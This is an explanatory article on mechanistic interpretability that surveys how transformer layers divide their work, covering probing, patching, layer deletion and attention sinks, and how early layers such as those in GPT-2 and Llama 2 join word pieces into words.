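# What early-layer mechanisms reveal about the division of labor inside transformers

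## How a transformer's layers work and how researchers test what each one does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and then predicts the next piece of text. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Engineers design the training procedure, but the layers develop their jobs during training without anyone specifying them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have found that the early layers (roughly the first third of the stack) join pieces of words into words, track position and retrieve stored facts about names. It is less clear how much later layers depend on this work, or whether anything important for safety is located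 at a particular depth. These questions matter in practice because a developer who wants to monitor or edit a model has to choose a layer at which to do it.

### From text to prediction

A competent model should continue the unfinished sentence "The marmots near the tree" with a plural verb such as "are". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that often has 100,000 entries or more. The tokenizer usually gives common words one token each and splits rarer ones, so the model might receive six tokens here: The, mar, mots, near, the, tree. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The embedding of "mots" does not yet identify the word as "marmots", because the model uses the same embedding wherever that token appears.

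From here on, each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions through many attention heads running in parallel. Each head compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. A head at "mots" might put most of its weight on "mar". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separate calculations.

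The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. Once a head has brought "mar" to the position of "mots", the MLP there can respond to the combination. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

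Write h_l for the residual stream at one position as it enters layer l. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer's whole effect is

h_(l+1) = h_l + attention + MLP

where the attention term depends on h_l at this position and the earlier ones, and the MLP term depends on h_l plus the attention term. Applying the formula layer after layer shows that the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers below have added. Nothing gets overwritten. A layer can remove information only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

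After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "tree" by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a function then converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

Without information about position, an attention head compares only the contents of vectors, so apart from the rule that it can look only backwards, it would treat a shuffled sentence much the same. Models therefore need a positional encoding. GPT-2 uses an absolute encoding, which adds a vector for each token's position to its embedding, so the position is in the residual stream from the start. A relative encoding leaves the embeddings unchanged and modifies the comparison inside attention, so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The most common version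 today rotates each of the two vectors that a head compares by an angle proportional to its position, so the difference between the angles reflects the distance. A model with a relative encoding is not given each token's absolute position, so its layers have to compute it if a task requires it.

### The limit on sequential depth

A result computed at layer 20 cannot feed layer 5 at the same position, because layers run in order, or at an earlier position, because attention heads read only backwards. It cannot feed layer 5 directly at a later position either. When the model processes the next token, layer 5 can read earlier positions only as they stood after the first four layers, even though their deeper results already exist. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the computation at position t and layer l can draw on earlier positions only from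 layers below l. What layer 20 writes at "mots" is therefore available only from layer 21 upward. It can reach lower layers only through the token that the model picks, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries fewer than 17 bits.

According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), if an intermediate result emerges too deep for the layers that need it, the model must recompute it in earlier layers or fail. What early layers supply matters mainly because a result has to be ready while enough layers remain to use it.

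Writing out intermediate steps loosens the limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys theoretical results on how much this helps. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what very shallow circuits can, but with T written steps it can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T.

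Wang and colleagues also tried removing the limit. They trained one-billion-parameter models that feed the top layer's vector back into the bottom along with the chosen token. These models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. The new design needs extra passes during training, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. But the same trained weights also did better on math and coding problems with the feedback on than with it off, so the limit does seem to hurt the performance of ordinary transformers.

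### The tests

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the vectors inside it. To find out whether layer 4 holds grammatical number, researchers record the layer-4 vectors for thousands of nouns and train the probe to separate singular from plural. Success shows that the information is there, but not that the model relies on it, and a powerful enough probe may be computing the answer itself. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task in which the labels are random. The credible part of the probe's score is the amount by which it exceeds the control score.

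The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. It takes very little compute, but it assumes that the vector is already in the format the output step expects, which is least likely in early layers. Even the Jacobian lens, a newer related method that accounts for how a change at one layer alters the final output, has this problem. According to Barez and colleagues, it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its readings from early layers are noisy. (These percentages are relative depths, which allow comparison between models of different sizes.) An unintelligible reading from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds no information.

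In ablation, researchers remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average, and check what stops working. They can also remove a single direction. If a probe reads a property along direction w, subtracting (h·w / |w|²)w from the vector h erases what the probe was reading, and any drop in performance suggests the model needed it. These results can mislead. Performance may stay the same because another pathway filled in for what was removed, or it may collapse only because later layers are receiving vectors unlike any in training.

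Activation patching is less disruptive. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as "The marmots near the tree" and "The marmot near the tree", copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the model's preference for "are" over "is" shifts. A shift shows that something at that layer and position causes the difference in output. It doesn't show what the copied vector contains or which layer put it there.

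Researchers use sparse features to try to identify what a model represents without listing the properties in advance. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, meaning that it may correspond to something identifiable that the model represents. A person or another model labels it by looking at the texts that activate it. A second training run can produce a somewhat different dictionary, and the labels remain guesses until someone intervenes on the feature and gets the expected change.

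### Readable, used, produced

These tests measure different things, and much confusion about layers comes from treating their results as interchangeable. Suppose a 12-layer model, with its layers counted from 1 (some papers count from 0), reads the marmot sentence. The MLP in layer 2 detects the pair "mar" and "mots" and writes "plural" into the residual stream at "mots". In layer 7, an attention head copies that information from "mots" to "tree", and later layers use the copy to favor "are". No other component uses or changes the plural information.

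A probe at "mots" will now succeed at every layer from 2 to 12, because nothing has erased the information that layer 2 produced. Patching in the vector from the singular sentence after layer 4 changes the prediction to "is". The same patch after layer 9 has no effect, because layer 7 has already copied the information to another position, yet the probe works equally well at both layers. If the probe happened to score highest at layer 9, a researcher relying on its accuracy would pick out a layer that plays no part in choosing the verb.

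Real networks show the same separation. In transformers that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes could read the count from object tokens in the final layer, although patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the answer, but probes recovered little about the count from them. Evidently a model can use information that probes can't easily read, a case the marmot example leaves out. These were vision models, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens with text. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that a probe relied on from those that the model's output was sensitive to. Ablating the features in both groups flipped the output far more often than ablating equally large sets that only the probe used. On text,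 *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 open-weight models and found that the syntax its probes extracted did not predict how well the models did on grammar tests.

The lowest layer at which a probe finds a piece of information is only a hint about which layer produced it. To establish the source, researchers must also compare the residual stream just before and just after a layer, or remove that layer's own contribution and see whether the information disappears from every layer above it.

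### The division-of-labor hypothesis and its older form

The hypothesis is that early layers do work tied to particular tokens and short phrases, including lookup (retrieving stored information from a recognised pattern), that later layers combine the results with the wider context, and that the last few prepare the output. One recent version names four stages. Probes can support the claim that the same jobs occur at similar relative depths in different models, but showing that later layers need the early layers' output requires interventions.

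BERT was a Google language model that read a whole sentence at once instead of from left to right. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that its layers followed the order of steps in older language software. They froze the 24-layer version and trained probes for eight labeling tasks, giving each probe access to one more layer at a time to measure how much it helped. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The same year, Jawahar and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme, with surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

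Tenney and colleagues reported a less tidy result than the slogan that grew out of their paper. The order held on average, but individual sentences often broke it. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT first classified Toronto as a city and switched to the sports team only after identifying Toronto as the target of "smoked". Information about meaning was also spread across nearly all the layers. They also warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

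*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) noted that in Jawahar's own results, performance on only one of the semantic tasks peaked at the last layer, while performance on three others peaked near the middle and then dropped considerably. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both 2019 studies and concluded that the pipeline "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those that followed layer depth.

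A weaker version also holds in much larger models. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared sentence vectors inside DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Paraphrases had dissimilar vectors in the early layers and similar ones in the central layers, as one would expect if the early layers mostly carry wording. Sentences with matching grammar but unrelated meanings had similar vectors at every depth. So meaning develops partway through the layers, but syntax is not a separate stage that ends before meaning begins. This evidence, too, is about what information can be read from the vectors.

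Fewer studies have tested the question by intervening on the model. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched the 12-layer GPT-2 and found that layers 0 to 3 had the strongest effect on the sentiment of individual words, and that this effect hardly varied with the surrounding sentence. Context such as negation and sarcasm mattered mainly in layers 8 to 11, although Hatua had predicted the middle layers. The early-layer result is more convincing than the late-layer one, because Hatua measured sentiment with a probe on the final layer, and patching a layer just before a probe is likely to change the probe's output whatever that layer normally does.

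*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on grammar in transformers. Among the 56 probing studies that reported a location, the signal was most often strongest in the middle layers, usually with weaker signals elsewhere. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results in the review, and 81% of the methods observed the model without intervening on it.

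## Deleting and swapping layers to see which ones depend on order

Deleting a layer is crude, but it doesn't require guessing first what the layer does. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from eight models, four from the GPT-2 family and four from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. They also swapped each pair of neighboring layers. Their other measurements cover 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including Microsoft's Phi.

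Deleting a layer meant that the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer below to the layer above. Swapping two adjacent layers meant running layer l+1 before layer l, with the other layers kept in order. The altered model was then compared with the original on ordinary text, using two measures: KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and how often both models ranked the same token first.

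The altered models kept 72–95% of the original's top predictions without retraining when the changed layers were not near either end of the stack. The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, gives the same range. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that not every layer needs the finished output of the layer before it.

The first layer was an exception in every model. When Lad and colleagues deleted it or swapped it with the second, the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

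Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding by converting a token's vector into the format that the rest of the stack uses. Attention heads in this layer can also read the embeddings of earlier tokens, so their claim that the layer depends only on the current token is too strong. The conversion idea still explains why deleting the layer does so much damage. The original embedding stays in the residual stream and still identifies the token, but in a form that the later layers never had to read during training.

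However, agreement on the next token of ordinary text is a lenient test of the middle layers. If a deletion changed 5% of tokens at random, a 100-token solution to a math problem would stay unchanged only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). Many of the changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can spoil the answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removed layer was in the middle or upper part of the stack.

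### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed that a model works in four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

Detokenization joins the pieces of words and names into units. If the early layers do this, their heads should attend mostly to nearby tokens, and Lad and colleagues found that they do. The share of attention on the previous five tokens is high in early layers and falls with depth. Some early heads also specialize in words the tokenizer has split.

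In the feature engineering stage, which runs to about the midpoint of the network, models compute properties that depend on context, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. Probes for word sense did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions, so the models seemed to hold the information without yet using it to choose a token. The evidence for this stage is the weakest of any. Even at the best layers, the probes scored below about 65% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and uncertain predictions from the logit lens mean little this far from the output.

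Around the midpoint, the logit-lens predictions begin to converge on the final one, and what Lad and colleagues call prediction neurons start to appear. These are MLP neurons whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and they are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. "Ensembling" is the idea that many such neurons each push weakly toward the right token. To test this, they trained probes on neurons in GPT-2 XL to detect whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons predicted this better than probes that used one, and occasionally better than the model itself.

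In roughly the last 10% of layers, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs write their largest vectors. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening. When they ran a five-layer block from the upper half of the model twice, the final distribution narrowed. Benchmark scores also improved when the block was at 80–90% of depth.

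The swaps offer some further support for a change at the midpoint. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, when an MLP from the feature-engineering stage ran one place early, its output was closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. MLPs from the following stage produced much the same output in either place. Neighboring layers in the feature-engineering stage therefore seem to do overlapping work, which would help to explain why swapping them does so little harm.

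Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and say that several stages may occur within one layer. The stages are also averages over many tokens, so an individual token may follow a different pattern.

### Compensation and unfamiliar inputs

Some of the middle layers' tolerance of deletion may be due to self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined how language models recall facts and found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. Late MLPs also help compensate. They normally lower the leading token's score, but can lower it less when an ablation weakens that token. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backup pathways by switching off random parts of the network during training.

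Unfamiliar inputs can instead exaggerate the damage. When Lad and colleagues swapped the first two layers, both layers still ran, but the model failed. The second layer received raw embeddings and the first received a vector that the second had already altered, and neither kind of input had reached that layer in training.

The collapse after deleting the first layer shows that the later layers depend on it. But the same collapse would occur if the first layer only converted formats and joined no words, so the attention patterns are much better evidence for the detokenization stage than the deletions are.

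### Mix-Compress-Refine

In many models, early layers supply the rest of the stack with a vector a thousand or more times the size of the others, which researchers call a massive activation. It appears at the first position, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced two previously separate puzzles to it in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*.

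The first puzzle is the attention sink, in which many middle-layer heads put nearly all their weight on the first position. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when there is nothing useful to copy. What these heads copy from the first position is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream.

The other is that the vectors in the middle layers look strangely compressed. To measure this, researchers stack the vectors at all positions into a matrix and calculate p_1, p_2 and so on, the shares of the matrix's total squared size that lie along each of its main directions. The entropy

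H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + ...)

is close to zero when one direction dominates. Let M be the squared length of the first vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a bound which implies that

p_1 ≥ M / (M + R)

If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 500 others, M/R is 2,000 and p_1 is at least 99.95%. The first vector's length alone would produce this compression, even if the other 500 vectors had not changed, so the compression is weak evidence that the model is discarding information about those tokens.

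An ablation confirmed the common cause. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the MLP in layer 0 (counting from 0) writes at the first position. The sinks disappeared from every layer, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Deleting this model's whole first layer would presumably remove the sinks too, which could be one way the deletion disrupts all the layers above. Losing the sinks can't fully explain the damage in every model, because deleting the first layer is also ruinous in the 24-layer Pythia 410M, where the massive activation appears only at layer 5.

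Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the massive activation to divide the stack into three phases. Up to about 20% of depth, attention is diffuse and mixes information from many positions, though in some models this phase lasts only a single layer. From 20% to 85%, the sinks mostly halt the mixing and the vectors are compressed. In the last 15%, the sinks fade and attention becomes local. In Pythia 410M, the strength of the sinks in the middle layers varied from prompt to prompt, while the early mixing hardly changed.

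This account conflicts with Lad and colleagues' description of attention as starting out local and becoming less so. Part of the conflict may come from how the two groups measured attention, since a head that divides its weight evenly among the eight nearest tokens is both local and diffuse. That doesn't explain the disagreement about the late layers, where one group reports attention becoming more local and the other less. A difference between models is not an obvious explanation either, because both groups studied Pythia 410M and 6.9B.

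The middle phase may also depend on design choices. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer, but the compression seemed weaker in variants with a gate on the attention output or a learned blend of information from different layers. The paper suggests this is because these models can filter information gradually and have less need of a sink.

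### How long attention matters

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested at which layer a model stops depending on earlier tokens. In four 32-layer models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, they changed the vectors only at the positions before the current one. At all of these positions, they either replaced the vectors at a given layer with noise of the same magnitude or froze them so that every higher layer read that layer's version.

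On questions about capital cities, freezing the top half of the layers barely hurt performance, and the models could tolerate noise in about the top 30%. In another test, the vector for "France" from one prompt replaced the vector for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" Swaps below about two-thirds of the models' depth changed the answer to Paris. With swaps above that point, the models still answered Rome, because later token positions had already collected the information needed.

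The transition point varied from a quarter of the way up in Llama 2 7B with freezing to more than three-quarters in Yi-6B with one kind of noise. It also varied by task. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral 7B needed properly processed earlier tokens until almost the last layer. On single-digit arithmetic, the model tolerated noise only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced its performance to chance.

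All these manipulations give a trained model inputs it did not encounter in training. Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *SHISHULM*, avoided that problem by training models without upper attention from the start. They removed attention from the top third of the stack and added some MLPs to keep the parameter count about equal. At 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) was 10.54, against 10.67 for the standard design. At the other four sizes, perplexity was within about 1% of the baseline. In the two smallest models, they also tried removing more attention layers, and performance dropped once fewer than about half remained.

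This is the best evidence that the upper layers don't need to read other positions to predict ordinary text. Kumar and Srinivasan tested their models mainly on perplexity and commonsense questions, so it is weaker evidence about arithmetic, where Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found attention necessary throughout.

### Computation that needs several layers

Deleting layers one at a time can miss work that several of them do together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give an exact definition of such work. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds to the residual stream when its input is h. For layer i and a later layer j, the joint component is

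U = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

or the difference that layer i's output makes to what layer j writes. If U is zero, layer j would have written the same thing without layer i. For three layers, Kim and Lim start from the result of running all three, subtract the results of running each pair, add back the results of running each layer alone and subtract the original input. What is left requires all three. A group of k layers takes 2^k runs, so they stopped at six and studied only groups of adjacent layers.

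Models acquire joint computation during training. Kim and Lim measured the ratio of the size of U to the size of the last layer's output in the group. For groups of six layers in Pythia 6.9B, this ratio rose from 0.02 at initialization to 1.40 at the last checkpoint. (It can exceed 1 because U combines actual outputs with hypothetical ones.) In Pythia 410M, the strongest interactions were in a band of early layers slightly above the bottom.

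To find out whether this affects predictions, they subtracted U from the residual stream as the model ran, and in a separate run subtracted a random vector of the same length. Removing U raised perplexity more than removing the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three in Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, against twofold for the random vector. For groups of four in Amber-7B, another open model, the factors were only 1.1 and 1.04. A random vector is a weak control, though, since most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions probably matter little to the model. The experiment therefore shows that the joint component is important, but not that it is more important than an equally large piece of what a layer writes independently.

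Kim and Lim also removed whole blocks, and here the early layers look much more fragile than Lad and colleagues' single deletions suggest. (The layer numbers below appear to count from 0.)

| Model | Layers | Perplexity when intact | After removing an early block | After removing a later block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 34.7 | 23,694 (layers 3–6) | 127 (layers 12–15) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 19.3 | 8,146 (layers 3–6) | 39 (layers 26–29) |
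| Amber-7B | 32 | 11.0 | 41 (layers 3–6) | 45 (layers 27–30) |

One possible reason is that an early layer can compensate for one missing neighbor but not for several at once. In Pythia 410M, the cause may be more specific. The four blocks of three or four layers whose removal ruined the model (3–5, 5–7, 3–6 and 5–8) all contain layer 5, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the massive activation appear, so some of the damage may come from losing the attention sinks. Neither study tests this.

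Amber-7B doesn't fit the pattern, and it isn't clear why. The amount of training text can't fully explain it, because OLMo-1B was trained on more text than Amber and is as easily damaged by changes to its early blocks as the Pythia models are. Heavy dependence on early blocks is evidently common, but a transformer can perform well without it.

### Running layers more than once

Running a block of layers twice can help only if the block can take its own output as input. The first layers convert embeddings and the last ones prepare scores, so the middle layers are the natural ones to repeat. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated a chosen range of layers in trained models without changing any weights, using interpolation to keep the vectors stable. Accuracy improved modestly but consistently on several benchmarks.

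Training the model to use the repetition allows a more direct comparison of depths. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) divided a 24-layer model into six blocks of four and, in the last phase of training, adapted one block at a time to run repeatedly. The best blocks to repeat were usually layers 8–11 and 12–15 (counting from 0), the middle third of the model. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) removed layers 4 and 5 from a 16-layer Llama model, looped layers 6–11, and ran the first four and last four layers once. After further training, the looping improved results on math problems.

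Repetition can also run from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues' models fed the top layer's vector back to the bottom, but *T^2MLR* (2026) found that a recurrent path through the middle layers consistently did better than one through the full stack. With such a path added and brief training on math, SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% after the same training without the path.

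The location of the useful layers is less settled than these results suggest. *CircuitProbe* (2026) describes experiments in which duplicating a few layers, with no training, raised reasoning scores by 5–16%. The layers that worked were 7–9 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B and 12–14 of 40 in Devstral-24B. These blocks lie at about 11–14% and 30–35% of depth, so at least the first is well inside the early layers, whereas Lad and colleagues got their benchmark gains near the top. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference. One of Lad and colleagues' benchmarks asks a model to choose the most likely ending to a sentence, and a sharper output distribution could help with that without helping to solve a math problem.

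### Where the boundaries fall

The accounts agree most closely about the final layers. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons peak about 85% of the way through the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who measured attention and vector sizes, found that their last phase starts at the same point.

The studies disagree about when tokens stop exchanging information. In the Mix-Compress-Refine account, mixing halts at 20% of depth or earlier. But replacing "Italy" with "France" still changed the answer well past the midpoint, so some heads must carry the country's identity upward long after most heads attend mainly to the sink. The claim that mixing halts can therefore be true only of the average head. Kumar and Srinivasan's finding that models need attention in about half of their layers also suggests a later boundary.

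Mix-Compress-Refine treats everything from 20% to 85% of depth as one phase, so it has no counterpart to Lad and colleagues' midpoint boundary. Models do seem to move toward a definite answer, but the depth at which this happens varies. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to rank the options in multiple-choice questions at each layer. Accuracy stayed near chance, then jumped at a single layer, which was layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (56% of depth) and layer 32 of 40 in Granite 3.3 2B (80%), counting from 1. Fine-tuning did not move the jump, but on a set of graduate-level science questions it came at layer 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite. The models may also have settled on an answer before the logit lens could read it.

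The end of detokenization is the least certain boundary. Lad and colleagues don't specify the layer where it ends. Mix-Compress-Refine defines its first phase, which may last only one layer, by how widely attention spreads rather than by whether the model has finished combining tokens into words.

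## How the first layers join word pieces into words

Detokenization was the first of Lad and colleagues' four stages, but the idea is older. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to the last piece of a split word or name. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which reached the model as "Libert" and "arian".

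*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 two-word compounds, such as "social security". Many neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, so none identified a compound by itself. Adding up the activations of three neurons in one layer did single out "social security". Phrases can share neurons because only one two-token phrase can end at each position, and the right phrase is the one that activates all three. The examples come from layers 1–3 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. Layer 0 can't detect phrases in these models because its attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP sees only the current token.

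### When whole words become readable

When the early layers join word pieces into a word, the pieces become harder to identify from the vector at the last piece. For *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. The probes used a token's vector to predict that token and the ones before it. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, it dropped for both "Star" and "Wars". Other tokens, including "Star", showed no such drop.

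Feucht and colleagues then used the size of the drop between layers 1 and 9 (counting from 0) to extract sequences that the models seem to treat as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, though the method missed most multi-token words in the articles. The share was 5% for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large and so splits fewer words into pieces. Its extracted sequences included stock phrases such as "thank you for your understanding".

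Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, asked when the vector at a word's last piece starts to represent the whole word. Their main results are for Llama 2 7B, and their layer numbers appear to count from 1. They took single-token words, such as "cats", and artificially split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the token embedding closest to the vector at the last piece. This is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the output matrix. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words had such a match in at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

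Words without a token of their own have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at each word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, in the place where the word should be. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time, though it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, the model couldn't produce the correct word from any layer's vector.

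This result suggests that "erasure" is a misleading name. Llama 2 7B can often spell out all the pieces of a word from a single vector taken from the early layers where the probes became less accurate at identifying those pieces. The information is still available, but apparently as the identity of a word, a form that a probe trained on tokens of every kind doesn't detect.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that, in the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word attended much more to the first piece than a single-token word did to the word before it. This attention then fell by up to about 90%. Next, they removed only the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect.

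That test is partly circular, because it removes whatever resembles the word and then checks whether the result resembles the word. A test on capital cities is more convincing. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. Some of the drop may be due to lost facts about the country, since an MLP output that resembles "France" could also carry those.

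Kaplan and colleagues conclude that attention first gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon". They applied the finding by turning the joined vectors into embeddings for new tokens. With these tokens added to its vocabulary, Llama 2 7B needed 10.5–14.5% fewer tokens to encode three datasets, and its accuracy at predicting the next token barely changed. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) extends the method to parts of words.

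### What GPT-2's weights show

Some of this process can be seen without running a model at all. Kamoda and colleagues studied the first layer of the 12-layer GPT-2. Its input is the sum of a token embedding e and a position vector p, divided by a scaling factor σ. The score that an attention head at position i gives to an earlier position j can therefore be split into separate terms:

score = e_i W e_j / (σ_i σ_j) + p_i W p_j / (σ_i σ_j) + four other terms

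where W is a matrix that the head learned in training. The first term depends almost entirely on which two tokens are involved, and the second on where they are.

Kamoda and colleagues calculated the token term for "iens" paired with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7 (counting from 0), "sap" and "Al" scored highest, completing "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" when paired with "Jackson". They then tested how well each head's token term identifies the tokens that most often come before a given token in web text. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, and two other heads scored about 0.8. These scores measure a preference for common pairs, which include full names as well as pieces of words.

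The position terms favor nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on web text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as expected from the weights. So the first layer has heads that attend to tokens that are both nearby and likely to belong with the current one. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain how the model avoids joining a complete word to the word before it. The weights also can't show whether later layers depend on what these heads copy.

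### Two steps in Llama 2 7B

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which components join word pieces into words. Their main experiments are on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the second.

They worked with 8,933 English words that the tokenizer encodes as one token, and split them artificially. This gave them a reference for each word, because they could compare what the model computes from "ta" and "ble" with what it computes from "table". Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity

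canonicity = (h_split · h_single) / (|h_split| |h_single|)

where h_split is the residual stream at the last piece after layer 30, and h_single is the stream at the intact word after the same layer. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter stopped one layer short of the end because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

Canonicity also predicts the model's behavior. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

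To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share one piece, where the model joins one word well and the other badly. "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48) share the last piece, so the model starts from the same embedding at that position, and any difference must come from the first piece through attention. "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share the first piece, so attention has almost the same information to copy, and the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last piece. The study used more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

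They then patched one activation at a time at the last piece, from the successful run into the failed one. If they patch "err|or" with an activation from "po|or", the question is how far the vector at layer 30 moves toward the vector for "poor". They report the result as a percentage of the gap closed:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

where each term is the similarity to the intact form of the successful word. On average the similarity was 0.43 in the failed run and 0.95 in the successful one.

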